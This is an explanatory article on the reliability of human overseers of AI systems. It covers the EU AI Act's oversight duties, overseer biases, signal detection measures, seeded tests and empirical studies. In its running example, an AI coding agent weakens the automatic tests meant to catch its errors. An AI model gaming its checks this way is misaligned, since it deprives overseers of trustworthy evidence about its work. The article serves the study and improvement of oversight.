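# Reliability of human oversight of AI systems and the bias of overseers

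## What human overseers do and the errors they make

Human overseers are people whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist might check a program's reading of a head scan before anyone treats the patient, or an engineer might review AI-written code before the company runs it.

Lawmakers and companies rely on overseers to catch failures that technical safeguards miss, and the European Union legally requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. But overseers also make mistakes, both by trusting what they should question and by doubting what they should accept or at least look into.

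### Monitoring and intervening

Legislation already requires human oversight of AI, but the term has long lacked an agreed meaning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a hospital cannot show that its oversight works just by producing a signature for every scan.

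Oversight must be deliberate under this definition, so an overseer is someone who holds the role, is trained for it and has a position in the organisation from which to act, not a colleague who happens to spot an error. Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or the norms of a profession. Gaube and colleagues argue that this works only if the relevant information reaches the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Correct interpretation is difficult because overseers' prior beliefs, and how serious they think each kind of error would be, affect how they read ambiguous signs. An overseer can intervene by correcting a single output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior or sending the system back for retraining.

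Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (she can do something that makes a difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the risk and the remedy), self-control (she is alert and free enough to carry out what she decides) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). Causal power is easy to leave out. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

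At a hypothetical company, an AI coding agent writes and submits changes to software with little human help, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each change before it goes live. Gaube and colleagues call this the real-time layer of oversight, in which people correct or stop single outputs before they do harm. Their own example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. An engineering team at the company works in the systemic layer. It follows the agent's record over weeks and adjusts or retrains the agent when the record worsens. In a hospital, this layer might consist of a system designer who watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer might, for instance, use patients' reports to order a retraining. The layers are roles, so one person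 can work in several.

People in one layer also depend on people in another. Suppose the reviewer notices that the agent keeps weakening the automatic tests that should catch its errors. Rejecting one change will not stop this, so she has to raise it with the team that can reconfigure the agent. Her message is a concern, meaning a report from a person, a test or a monitor that an AI system or its safeguards may be faulty. Somebody then has to judge the concern, much as she judges the code.

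### Judging outputs and judging concerns

The reviewer's decision about a change can turn out in four ways.

| | The reviewer accepts the change | The reviewer rejects the change |
|---|---|---|
| The change is sound | Correct acceptance: a working repair goes live | Mistaken rejection: the company loses a working repair |
| The change is faulty | Over-reliance: the fault goes live | Correct rejection: the fault stays out |

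The company's decision about the concern also has four outcomes. Pursuing a concern means examining it, and no one has to believe it first.

| | The company pursues the concern | The company dismisses the concern |
|---|---|---|
| The concern is true | Correct pursuit: engineers find that the agent does weaken the tests | Mistaken dismissal: the agent goes on weakening the tests |
| The concern is false | Needless inquiry: engineers spend time and find that the tests are in order | Correct dismissal: work continues, and nothing was wrong |

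Scepticism pushes decisions towards the right-hand column of both tables, but with opposite effects on safety. When the reviewer doubts a change, it does not go live, which reduces the company's risk from the agent. But a manager who doubts the concern about the tests lets the agent carry on as before, and that increases the risk. A general instruction to "be more sceptical" is therefore close to useless unless it also tells people what to be sceptical about. A manager could follow it fully by asking for more and more proof before anyone looks at the tests.

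Either kind of doubt can be wrong, and the term "mistaken scepticism" covers both errors, mistaken rejection and mistaken dismissal. The two rarely do equal harm. In the coding case, a mistaken rejection loses one repair, which the agent or a colleague can submit again, whereas a mistaken dismissal leaves in place a fault that affects every later change. A mistaken rejection can do more harm in a hospital, where a single one may mean that nobody acts on a correct diagnosis.

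A reviewer's strictness about a system's outputs is not good evidence that she is open to concerns about the system, so an organisation that wants to know about both has to record both. Some people probably do follow a single pattern, in which those who trust the system over-rely on its outputs and dismiss concerns, while those who doubt it do the reverse. But a reviewer who rejects many changes may dismiss a colleague's concern because her strictness makes her confident that she will catch whatever the agent gets wrong.

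The tables work only if someone can eventually tell which row a case belongs in. With software this is often possible, because faulty code tends to fail sooner or later. In other work, people may disagree about the standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose maker treats the selection of candidates as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 30% and the men's 40%, a ratio of 75%, so by the maker's standard an overseer should flag the result. The employer may still judge the selection fair and consider the numbers insufficient evidence. European discrimination law provides no formula to settle the matter, and courts have relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.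 Whether an overseer who flags this list has made a mistaken rejection depends on whose standard applies, so nobody can count her errors without first choosing a standard.

### Three biases behind the errors

Psychologists use "bias" to mean a systematic error in reasoning, as opposed to an occasional slip. Three biases matter most for overseers.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. For example, a reviewer sees a failing test, reads the agent's comment that the test is out of date, and believes the comment. The usual explanation is that people attend less to a system that works well most of the time. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational for them to turn to other tasks, and that if nothing bad follows, they slide into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". They typically end up relying on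 the system too much, and on this account, improving a system can make people less reliable at overseeing it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It typically leads to mistaken rejection. For example, the reviewer throws out the agent's repair and writes her own, although the company's records show that the agent's repairs of this type break less often than hers. How the two tendencies combine in one person is an open question. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether they might cancel each other out, but do not have an answer.

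Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can push a judgement in any direction. A reviewer who thinks the agent careless will see carelessness in code that is unusual but sound. A manager who thinks the agent excellent will read a concern about it as a misunderstanding, and will look for and find signs that the person who raised it was confused. The bias can therefore lead to any of the errors in the two tables. It is also the only one of the three biases that directly affects how people treat a colleague's concern, where no machine is giving advice.

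Bias does not always lead to error, because a biased overseer can be right by accident, and many errors have other causes. People miss things when they are tired or have too little time. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward accepting outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the report. Badly designed jobs can also lead some people to override outputs because they want to feel needed. An organisation that blames such errors on its reviewers' psychology will train the reviewers when it should change the job.

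### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The article would probably not apply to the reviewer of an ordinary coding agent.

Strictly speaking, Article 14 places its duties on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and not on the overseer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system to the deployer (the organisation that uses it) in such a way that overseers are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

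- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

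For remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by features such as the face, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

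None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's July 2026 press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

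Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act's clause on automation bias is poorly targeted. The research they review traces the bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, the complexity of the task, the user's training and accountability, and the way the interface presents information. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest, and the Act does not mention automation bias among the deployer's obligations. The clause requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, so a provider might treat a written notice as enough, though a notice does not help a reviewer who has more changes in her queue than she can read. The bias is also hard to prove, because a single bad decision seldom shows it. A court would probably depend on experts to examine the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps for decisions made too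 fast.

The list of causes behind this criticism comes largely from research on other kinds of automation, and Laux and Ruschemeier say they assume it also applies to the oversight of AI. Article 14 as a whole is also broader than its clause on bias. Its opening paragraph requires providers to design systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier argue from the word "effectively" that this clause should oblige providers to take measures that make the bias less likely, and that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. That reading is plausible, but it is the interpretation of two scholars. They also want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty covers every relevant bias and changes as knowledge does.

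Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation for the choice in its legislative history. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override a system but does not mention the opposite error, rejecting sound outputs. Its requirement that overseers understand the system's capacities should make them less prone to this error. But a provider that wants to limit its legal risk may have reason to encourage overseers to doubt its system, for example by displaying warnings about the reliability of each result. The deployer and the people whose cases the overseer decides would then bear the consequences of the mistaken rejections.

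One can defend the imbalance as a choice in favour of human autonomy. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reconstruction, the law tolerates human error as long as the error does not hand decisions to machines. This defence is strongest when rejecting an output leaves people roughly where they were, and much weaker when rejection causes harm, as when nobody acts on a correct diagnosis. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, the most demanding form of effective oversight includes reducing the risks that human intervention introduces. The mistaken dismissal of an overseer's concern is even further from Article 14's focus on outputs and controls. The article requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but has no rule on how an organisation should examine a concern once an overseer raises it.

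## Measuring how well an overseer tells faulty outputs from sound ones

An organisation that records its overseers' decisions can easily work out how often they override the system. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Human review* that organisations should log every override with the reviewer's reasons. It also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

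Routine agreement is a fair reason to look more closely at a reviewer. But nobody can judge her work from her override rate or her agreement rate (the share of outputs she accepts), because neither measures whether she rejects the right outputs. In an invented example, a coding agent submits 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and three reviewers each check all of them. Each reviewer rejects 125 changes, an override rate of 12.5%.

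| | Faulty changes rejected (of 50) | Sound changes rejected (of 950) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50 | 75 | 12.5% |
| Reviewer B | 30 | 95 | 12.5% |
| Reviewer C | 6 | 119 | 12.5% |

Reviewer A catches every fault. Reviewer C rejects 125 changes, about one in eight of the faulty ones and one in eight of the sound ones, as we would expect if she picked them at random.

The share of correct decisions is not much better as a measure. Reviewer B decides 885 of the 1,000 changes correctly, because she rejects 30 faulty ones and accepts 855 sound ones. A reviewer who accepted everything without reading it would get 950 right. When faults are rare, a company that rewards this kind of accuracy gives its reviewers an incentive to accept changes without reading them.

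### Sensitivity and criterion

All these figures combine how well the reviewer can tell faulty changes from sound ones with how readily she rejects changes. Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how well people hear a faint tone, and later applied it to medical diagnosis, juries and factory inspection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight works only if overseers reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, how well she detects errors, from her response bias, her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

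The theory assumes that each change leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some sound changes look suspicious. A plot of how often each degree of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, one for sound changes and one for faulty ones. The reviewer rejects any change that looks more suspicious than a certain level, called her criterion. Her hit rate is the share of faulty changes above that level, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes above it. If she lowers the criterion, both rates rise. She can catch more faults without raising more false alarms only if the two curves overlap less.

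Two formulas recover the position of the curves and the criterion from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a share and returns the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faulty changes from sound ones. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards accepting changes, and a negative c means she leans towards rejecting them.

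The entry on signal detection theory in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, omits the minus sign from the formula for c, so anyone who copies it will mistake strict overseers for lenient ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes an example that can be used to check a spreadsheet. A hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 should give a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5.

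Reviewer B has a hit rate of 30/50, or 0.60, and a false-alarm rate of 95/950, or 0.10. The corresponding z values are 0.253 and −1.282, so her d′ is 1.535 and her c is 0.51. Reviewer C has a d′ of about 0. Reviewer A's hit rate of 1 has no finite z value. The usual fix, which OECS recommends, is to replace it with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of faulty items. This gives her a hit rate of 0.99 and a d′ of about 3.7. The three reviewers have the same override rate but differ greatly in sensitivity.

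Of Reviewer B's 125 rejections, 95 (76%) are mistaken, mostly because faults are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 changes were faulty and she rejected faulty and sound changes at the same rates as before, she would reject 300 faulty changes and 50 sound ones, and only 14% of her rejections would be mistaken. A difference in the share of mistaken rejections between two systems may therefore reflect how often each system produces faults more than how well its reviewers detect them.

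### What an instruction to be more sceptical changes

Suppose the company tells Reviewer B to be more sceptical, and she moves her criterion to the midpoint, where c is 0. Her d′ stays at 1.535 because the instruction doesn't help her tell good code from bad. She now rejects about 39 of the faulty changes and about 210 of the sound ones. The table compares this with the result if she instead kept her old false-alarm rate and her d′ rose to 2.5, perhaps because the company gave her better test results.

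| | Faulty changes rejected (of 50) | Sound changes rejected (of 950) | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer B at first (d′ 1.5, c 0.51) | 30 | 95 | 76% |
| After the instruction (d′ 1.5, c 0) | 39 | 210 | 84% |
| With better evidence (d′ 2.5, c 0.03) | 44 | 95 | 68% |

With the instruction, the reviewer catches nine more faulty outputs but also wrongly rejects 115 more sound ones. A manager who looked only at the hit rate, which rises from 60% to 78%, would conclude that the reviewer had improved.

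Research on juries supports the assumption that instructions affect the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished the guilty from the innocent. Some instructions might still raise d′. Telling a reviewer to be more sceptical doesn't tell her where to look, but telling her to run the failing test herself before deciding could well help, because she would then check something she would otherwise have taken on trust.

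The distinction between sensitivity and response bias also matters when performance falls. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. The remedies that came from this finding would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead. A company whose reviewers' hit rate drops after lunch should find out whether their sensitivity or their response bias has changed before it buys them better screens.

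### How to run a seeded test

Calculating d′ and c requires knowing which outputs were faulty. Organisations seldom know this from daily work, because few people re-examine an output after an overseer has rejected it. They can address this by adding seeded cases, which are items with known right answers, to the overseer's queue.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests of compliance with the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between checklists and empirical studies of overseers at work. Their sample checklist items include whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick both boxes for Reviewer C. Empirical testing would reveal her shortcomings, but it costs much more and needs people who know how to design and analyse studies. Langer, Lazar and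 Baum suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. An undated opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written when the Act was still a proposal, went further and called for mandatory randomised trials of human oversight in high-risk applications. A seeded test is cheaper than such a trial and can run during ordinary work, but it measures only detection.

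The organisation begins by choosing the cases. Faults from its own incident records are the best source, because somebody has already missed them. It helps to prepare a faulty and a sound version of each case. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test of language models that audit other models' work. Each of its 19 tasks came with one recommendation that met all of a user's requirements and another that broke exactly one. Human reviewers should each see only one version of a case, because the second would remind them of the first. The cases should also vary in difficulty. Gaube and colleagues point out that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. A reviewer's d′ therefore applies to a particular set of faults, and may be high for typing errors but low for security holes.

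Next, the organisation has to hide the test cases by delivering them in the same format and at the same pace as real work. The reviewer may know that tests take place, but not which items are tests. The cases should also be spread thinly through the real work. People who expect few faults want more evidence before they report one, so a queue in which half the items are faulty would probably shift the reviewer's criterion, and the c measured in the test would then not apply to her ordinary work. Someone else has to intercept every seeded fault she accepts before it goes live or anyone uses it to treat a patient. The ICO lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping", as an option but not an expectation. In it, the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

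The queue must also contain sound outputs that look suspicious. According to the OECS entry, researchers still make the mistake of testing people on only one of the two types of item. A reviewer who rejects everything gets full marks on a test containing only faulty changes. Adding plainly sound changes hardly improves the test, because even a careless reviewer will accept them. A better pair for the coding agent would be a change that deletes an outdated automatic test and a change that deletes one the company still needs. Both look bad at first, and only a reviewer who checks will tell them apart. The test should also include ordinary sound changes, scored separately, because the false-alarm rate on the suspicious-looking ones will be higher than in daily work.

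Reviewers should name the fault whenever they reject a change. A reviewer who rejects a change with a security hole because she dislikes its variable names has scored a hit by luck. Chen and colleagues recorded separately whether each rejection of a faulty recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation broke. Their results also show that a hit rate alone is a poor measure of reliability. Their models caught over 99% of the planted errors, but the strictest wrongly rejected up to 96% of the correct recommendations.

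The sample size needs to be fixed in advance, so that nobody can stop the test when the result happens to look good. Small samples give very imprecise results. In another invented example, the company seeds 20 faulty changes and 80 sound ones, and Reviewer B rejects 12 of the faulty changes and 8 of the sound ones. Her rates are still 0.60 and 0.10, so her d′ is still 1.535. Each rate adds approximately p(1 − p) / (n × h²) to the variance of d′, where p is the rate, n is the number of items behind it and h is the height of the standard normal curve at z(p). The hit rate adds 0.080 and the false-alarm rate adds 0.037, and the square root of their sum, 0.34, is the standard error of d′. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.9 to about 2.2.

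That is a wide range. With c at 0, a reviewer at the bottom would catch 67% of the faults and reject 33% of the sound changes, while one at the top would catch 86% and reject 14%. Four times as many cases of each type would halve the width of the interval, to between 1.2 and 1.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 faulty changes, so adding only sound ones would help little. Rechecking a sample of ordinary work is not enough for the same reason. A sample of 100 ordinary changes would contain about five faults, and if she caught three of them, with the same false-alarm rate, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.7.

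Seeded faults are harder to recognize as tests when they are rare, but it then takes longer to collect enough of them. At one seeded fault per 100 changes, a reviewer must check 2,000 changes to encounter 20 faults. A company can reach a usable number sooner by pooling results from several reviewers, but the pooled result measures the team's performance and can hide a weak reviewer.

The organisation has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because d′ and c do not determine how strict a reviewer should be. In the example of 1,000 changes, moving Reviewer B from her first criterion to the midpoint is worthwhile if one missed fault is worse than about 13 mistaken rejections (115 divided by 9). If a missed fault is k times as bad as a mistaken rejection, the best criterion is c = ln(19/k) / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm and 19 is the number of sound changes for every faulty one.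 When k is 19, the midpoint is best. When k is 50, Reviewer B should lower c to about −0.6, and she would then catch 46 of the 50 faults and reject 423 sound changes. A company that cannot accept losing almost half its sound changes needs a reviewer with a higher d′ or a better agent, since urging the present reviewer to do better will not help.

Finally, the organisation repeats the test. Langer, Lazar and Baum don't specify how often, but mention updates to the AI system and changes of personnel as possible occasions. Both seem right; an update, for example, can replace familiar faults with new ones. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, is the report of the 2025 seminar behind Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight. It notes that organisations can achieve effective oversight only iteratively, and lists long-term performance among the things to measure.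 Testing at different times of day would also show whether reviewers tire. Each round needs new cases, because reviewers may have told one another about the old ones.

### Disputed answers and artificial faults

A seeded test needs an accurate answer key. The "faulty" labels are fairly reliable because somebody planted the faults, but the "sound" labels are less so, since "sound" may only mean that nobody has found anything wrong yet. If a reviewer rejects a supposedly sound change and names a specific fault, an independent expert should check it before anyone records a false alarm. Otherwise the test will penalise the best reviewers for finding faults its designers missed.

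Whether an output is fair, as in the earlier hiring example, depends on the standard used. Langer, Baum and Schlicker hold that signal detection theory still applies once someone has chosen a standard, but the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose an overseer checks 100 shortlists from a hiring system and flags 24 (the figures are again invented). By a standard that compares the selection rates of men and women, 20 of the lists are unfair, and she has flagged 16 of those and 8 of the other 80. Her d′ is 2.1. By a second standard, which compares only qualified applicants, 10 lists are unfair, and she has flagged 5 of those and 19 of the other 90. Her d′ for the same decisions is now 0.8. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that the various definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, so further testing cannot produce a single correct figure. The organisation should choose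 its standard before the test, tell the overseers what it is, and state it whenever it reports the result.

Planted faults may also differ from the ones the system makes in real use. In Chen and colleagues' test, every faulty recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the review that exposed it was always on the screen. They say that their results do not extend to concealed errors. People can plant only the faults they think of, and a coding agent may fail in ways that nobody at the company has imagined. Comparing the planted faults with those that later surface in live work provides a partial check. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted security holes but keep missing real ones, the planted ones are probably too easy, and d′ overstates how well reviewers detect real faults.

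The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as particularly doubtful. If either condition fails, a strict and a lenient reviewer who are equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones can end up with different values of d′. Accept-or-reject decisions do not contain enough information to test these conditions, but ratings do, so a company can ask reviewers to rate each seeded change from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly faulty). An analyst then counts only the sixes as rejections, then the fives and sixes, and so on, which yields five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without relying on a single criterion. An area of 0.5 means that the reviewer is guessing, and an area of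 1 means that she rates every faulty change higher than every sound one.

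## What tests of overseers have found

Researchers have tested overseers in courts, hospitals, a child-welfare office, hiring, lending and quiz tournaments. They have found both over-reliance and mistaken rejection, sometimes in the same people doing the same task. Most of these studies report how often people followed the system and whether the final decisions were better or worse than the system's own. They do not separate an overseer's sensitivity (d′) from her criterion (c).

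Much of the evidence is also old by the standards of AI. The court and child-welfare studies below concern statistical risk scores that officials used between 2016 and 2020. These studies are better evidence of how people treat a machine's advice than of how good such advice is today.

### Rejecting sound outputs

People relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, according to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Some preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Giving people some control over the algorithm reduced this aversion. The research includes work on forecasting MBA students' performance from their admissions data. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the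 term "algorithm aversion" to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

Any algorithm or person forecasting human behaviour will sometimes be wrong. An algorithm's mistake is therefore a poor reason for an overseer to override it unless she also knows how often her own forecasts are wrong.

Bail decisions show the harm that overriding an algorithm can do outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimates each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial, such as missing a court date or committing a new offence, and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the recommendation and can override it. The decisions date from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of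 Economic Research, which issued the study as a working paper.

A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, whether or not she predicts it well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which is close to comparing sensitivity while holding the criterion fixed. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which was possible because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. The people released by lenient judges therefore resembled some of those detained by stricter ones.

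At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm alone. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. They appear to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. When Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what mattered in setting money bail, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another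 defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive, but their estimate of the judges' performance held up under several definitions of misconduct.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists also give a machine's advice too little weight. In their experiment, showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. Agarwal and colleagues' August 2026 revision has the same findings.

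They attribute the result to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as statistically independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect disease because of the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had relied on a different sign. A radiologist who ignores this counts the shadow twice. She can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still become too confident when it agrees with her.

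Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This policy would be hard to reconcile with a legal duty to have a person oversee the AI.

### Missed help and bad advice in the same experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and found that over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of them between 2015 and 2025. But incident records are a poor guide to the balance between over-reliance and the rejection of sound outputs, because such a rejection seldom causes an incident that anyone would report, whereas experiments can count both errors.

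In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested human overseers at two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players, in nine teams, and 16 AI agents. In one part of the contest, a team first agreed on an answer. It then saw two agents' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Comparing the team's first and final answers showed whether the agents had helped or misled it.

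On balance, the agents helped the teams a great deal. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt the right one 3.9% of the time when an agent offered it, and teams that started with the right answer gave it up for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

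The first of these percentages is a share of the chances to be helped, and the second is a share of the occasions when the team started with the right answer. They therefore cannot be added together, and they do not show on their own that missed help was the more frequent error. In an invented example, a team that has 200 chances to be helped and starts with the right answer 600 times would, at these rates, miss help about 8 times and be misled about 10 times. The published rates should also be read with some caution, because the two groups behind them cannot overlap, yet their sizes add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the paper reports.

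Teams missed help much more often when one agent gave the right answer but the other repeated the team's wrong one. They kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases, though there were only 31. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the teams could also see two votes against one, and siding with a majority is often sensible. The agents' confidence scores were little help, since choosing the answer with the higher score worked about as well as chance when the humans and the AI disagreed.

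In another part of the contest, agents could answer without asking the team, and a team could mute an agent it distrusted. Teams usually trusted agents for too long. In hindsight, 73% of the muting decisions came too late. Another 18% came too early, and these missed the best moment by more, an average of 9.8 questions in a round of 20. Gor and colleagues think a few early mistakes led teams to give up on agents that would have earned them points later, much as in the research on algorithm aversion.

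The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. The organisers wrote the questions to exploit weaknesses in both people and AI. Better agents would give teams more chances to be helped and fewer to be misled, so missed help could make up a larger share of errors even if the players behaved as before.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

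An overseer of a hiring system can leave its discrimination uncorrected or add her own. To test this, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who did well.

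Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told those with AI advice which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

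Yet participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion fits the low rate of agreement, but it does not explain why the generic AI turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. Participants still accepted enough of the advice to pass on its bias.

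The overseers' own preferences also affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so they added their own bias whichever system advised them.

The incentives may have contributed to this result. Participants earned money for choosing good performers, not for being fair, and the generic AI predicted performance better (about 91% accuracy, against 85% for the fair AI). Employers may well create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

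### Overseers who were right to doubt

The strongest evidence that overseers can correct a faulty system comes from a technical error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will later enter care or be the subject of another call. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when the estimated risk of entering care was highest. Some of the scores were wrong, partly because the database returned zeros where a family's record contained other values.

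De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool came into use. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations largely supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

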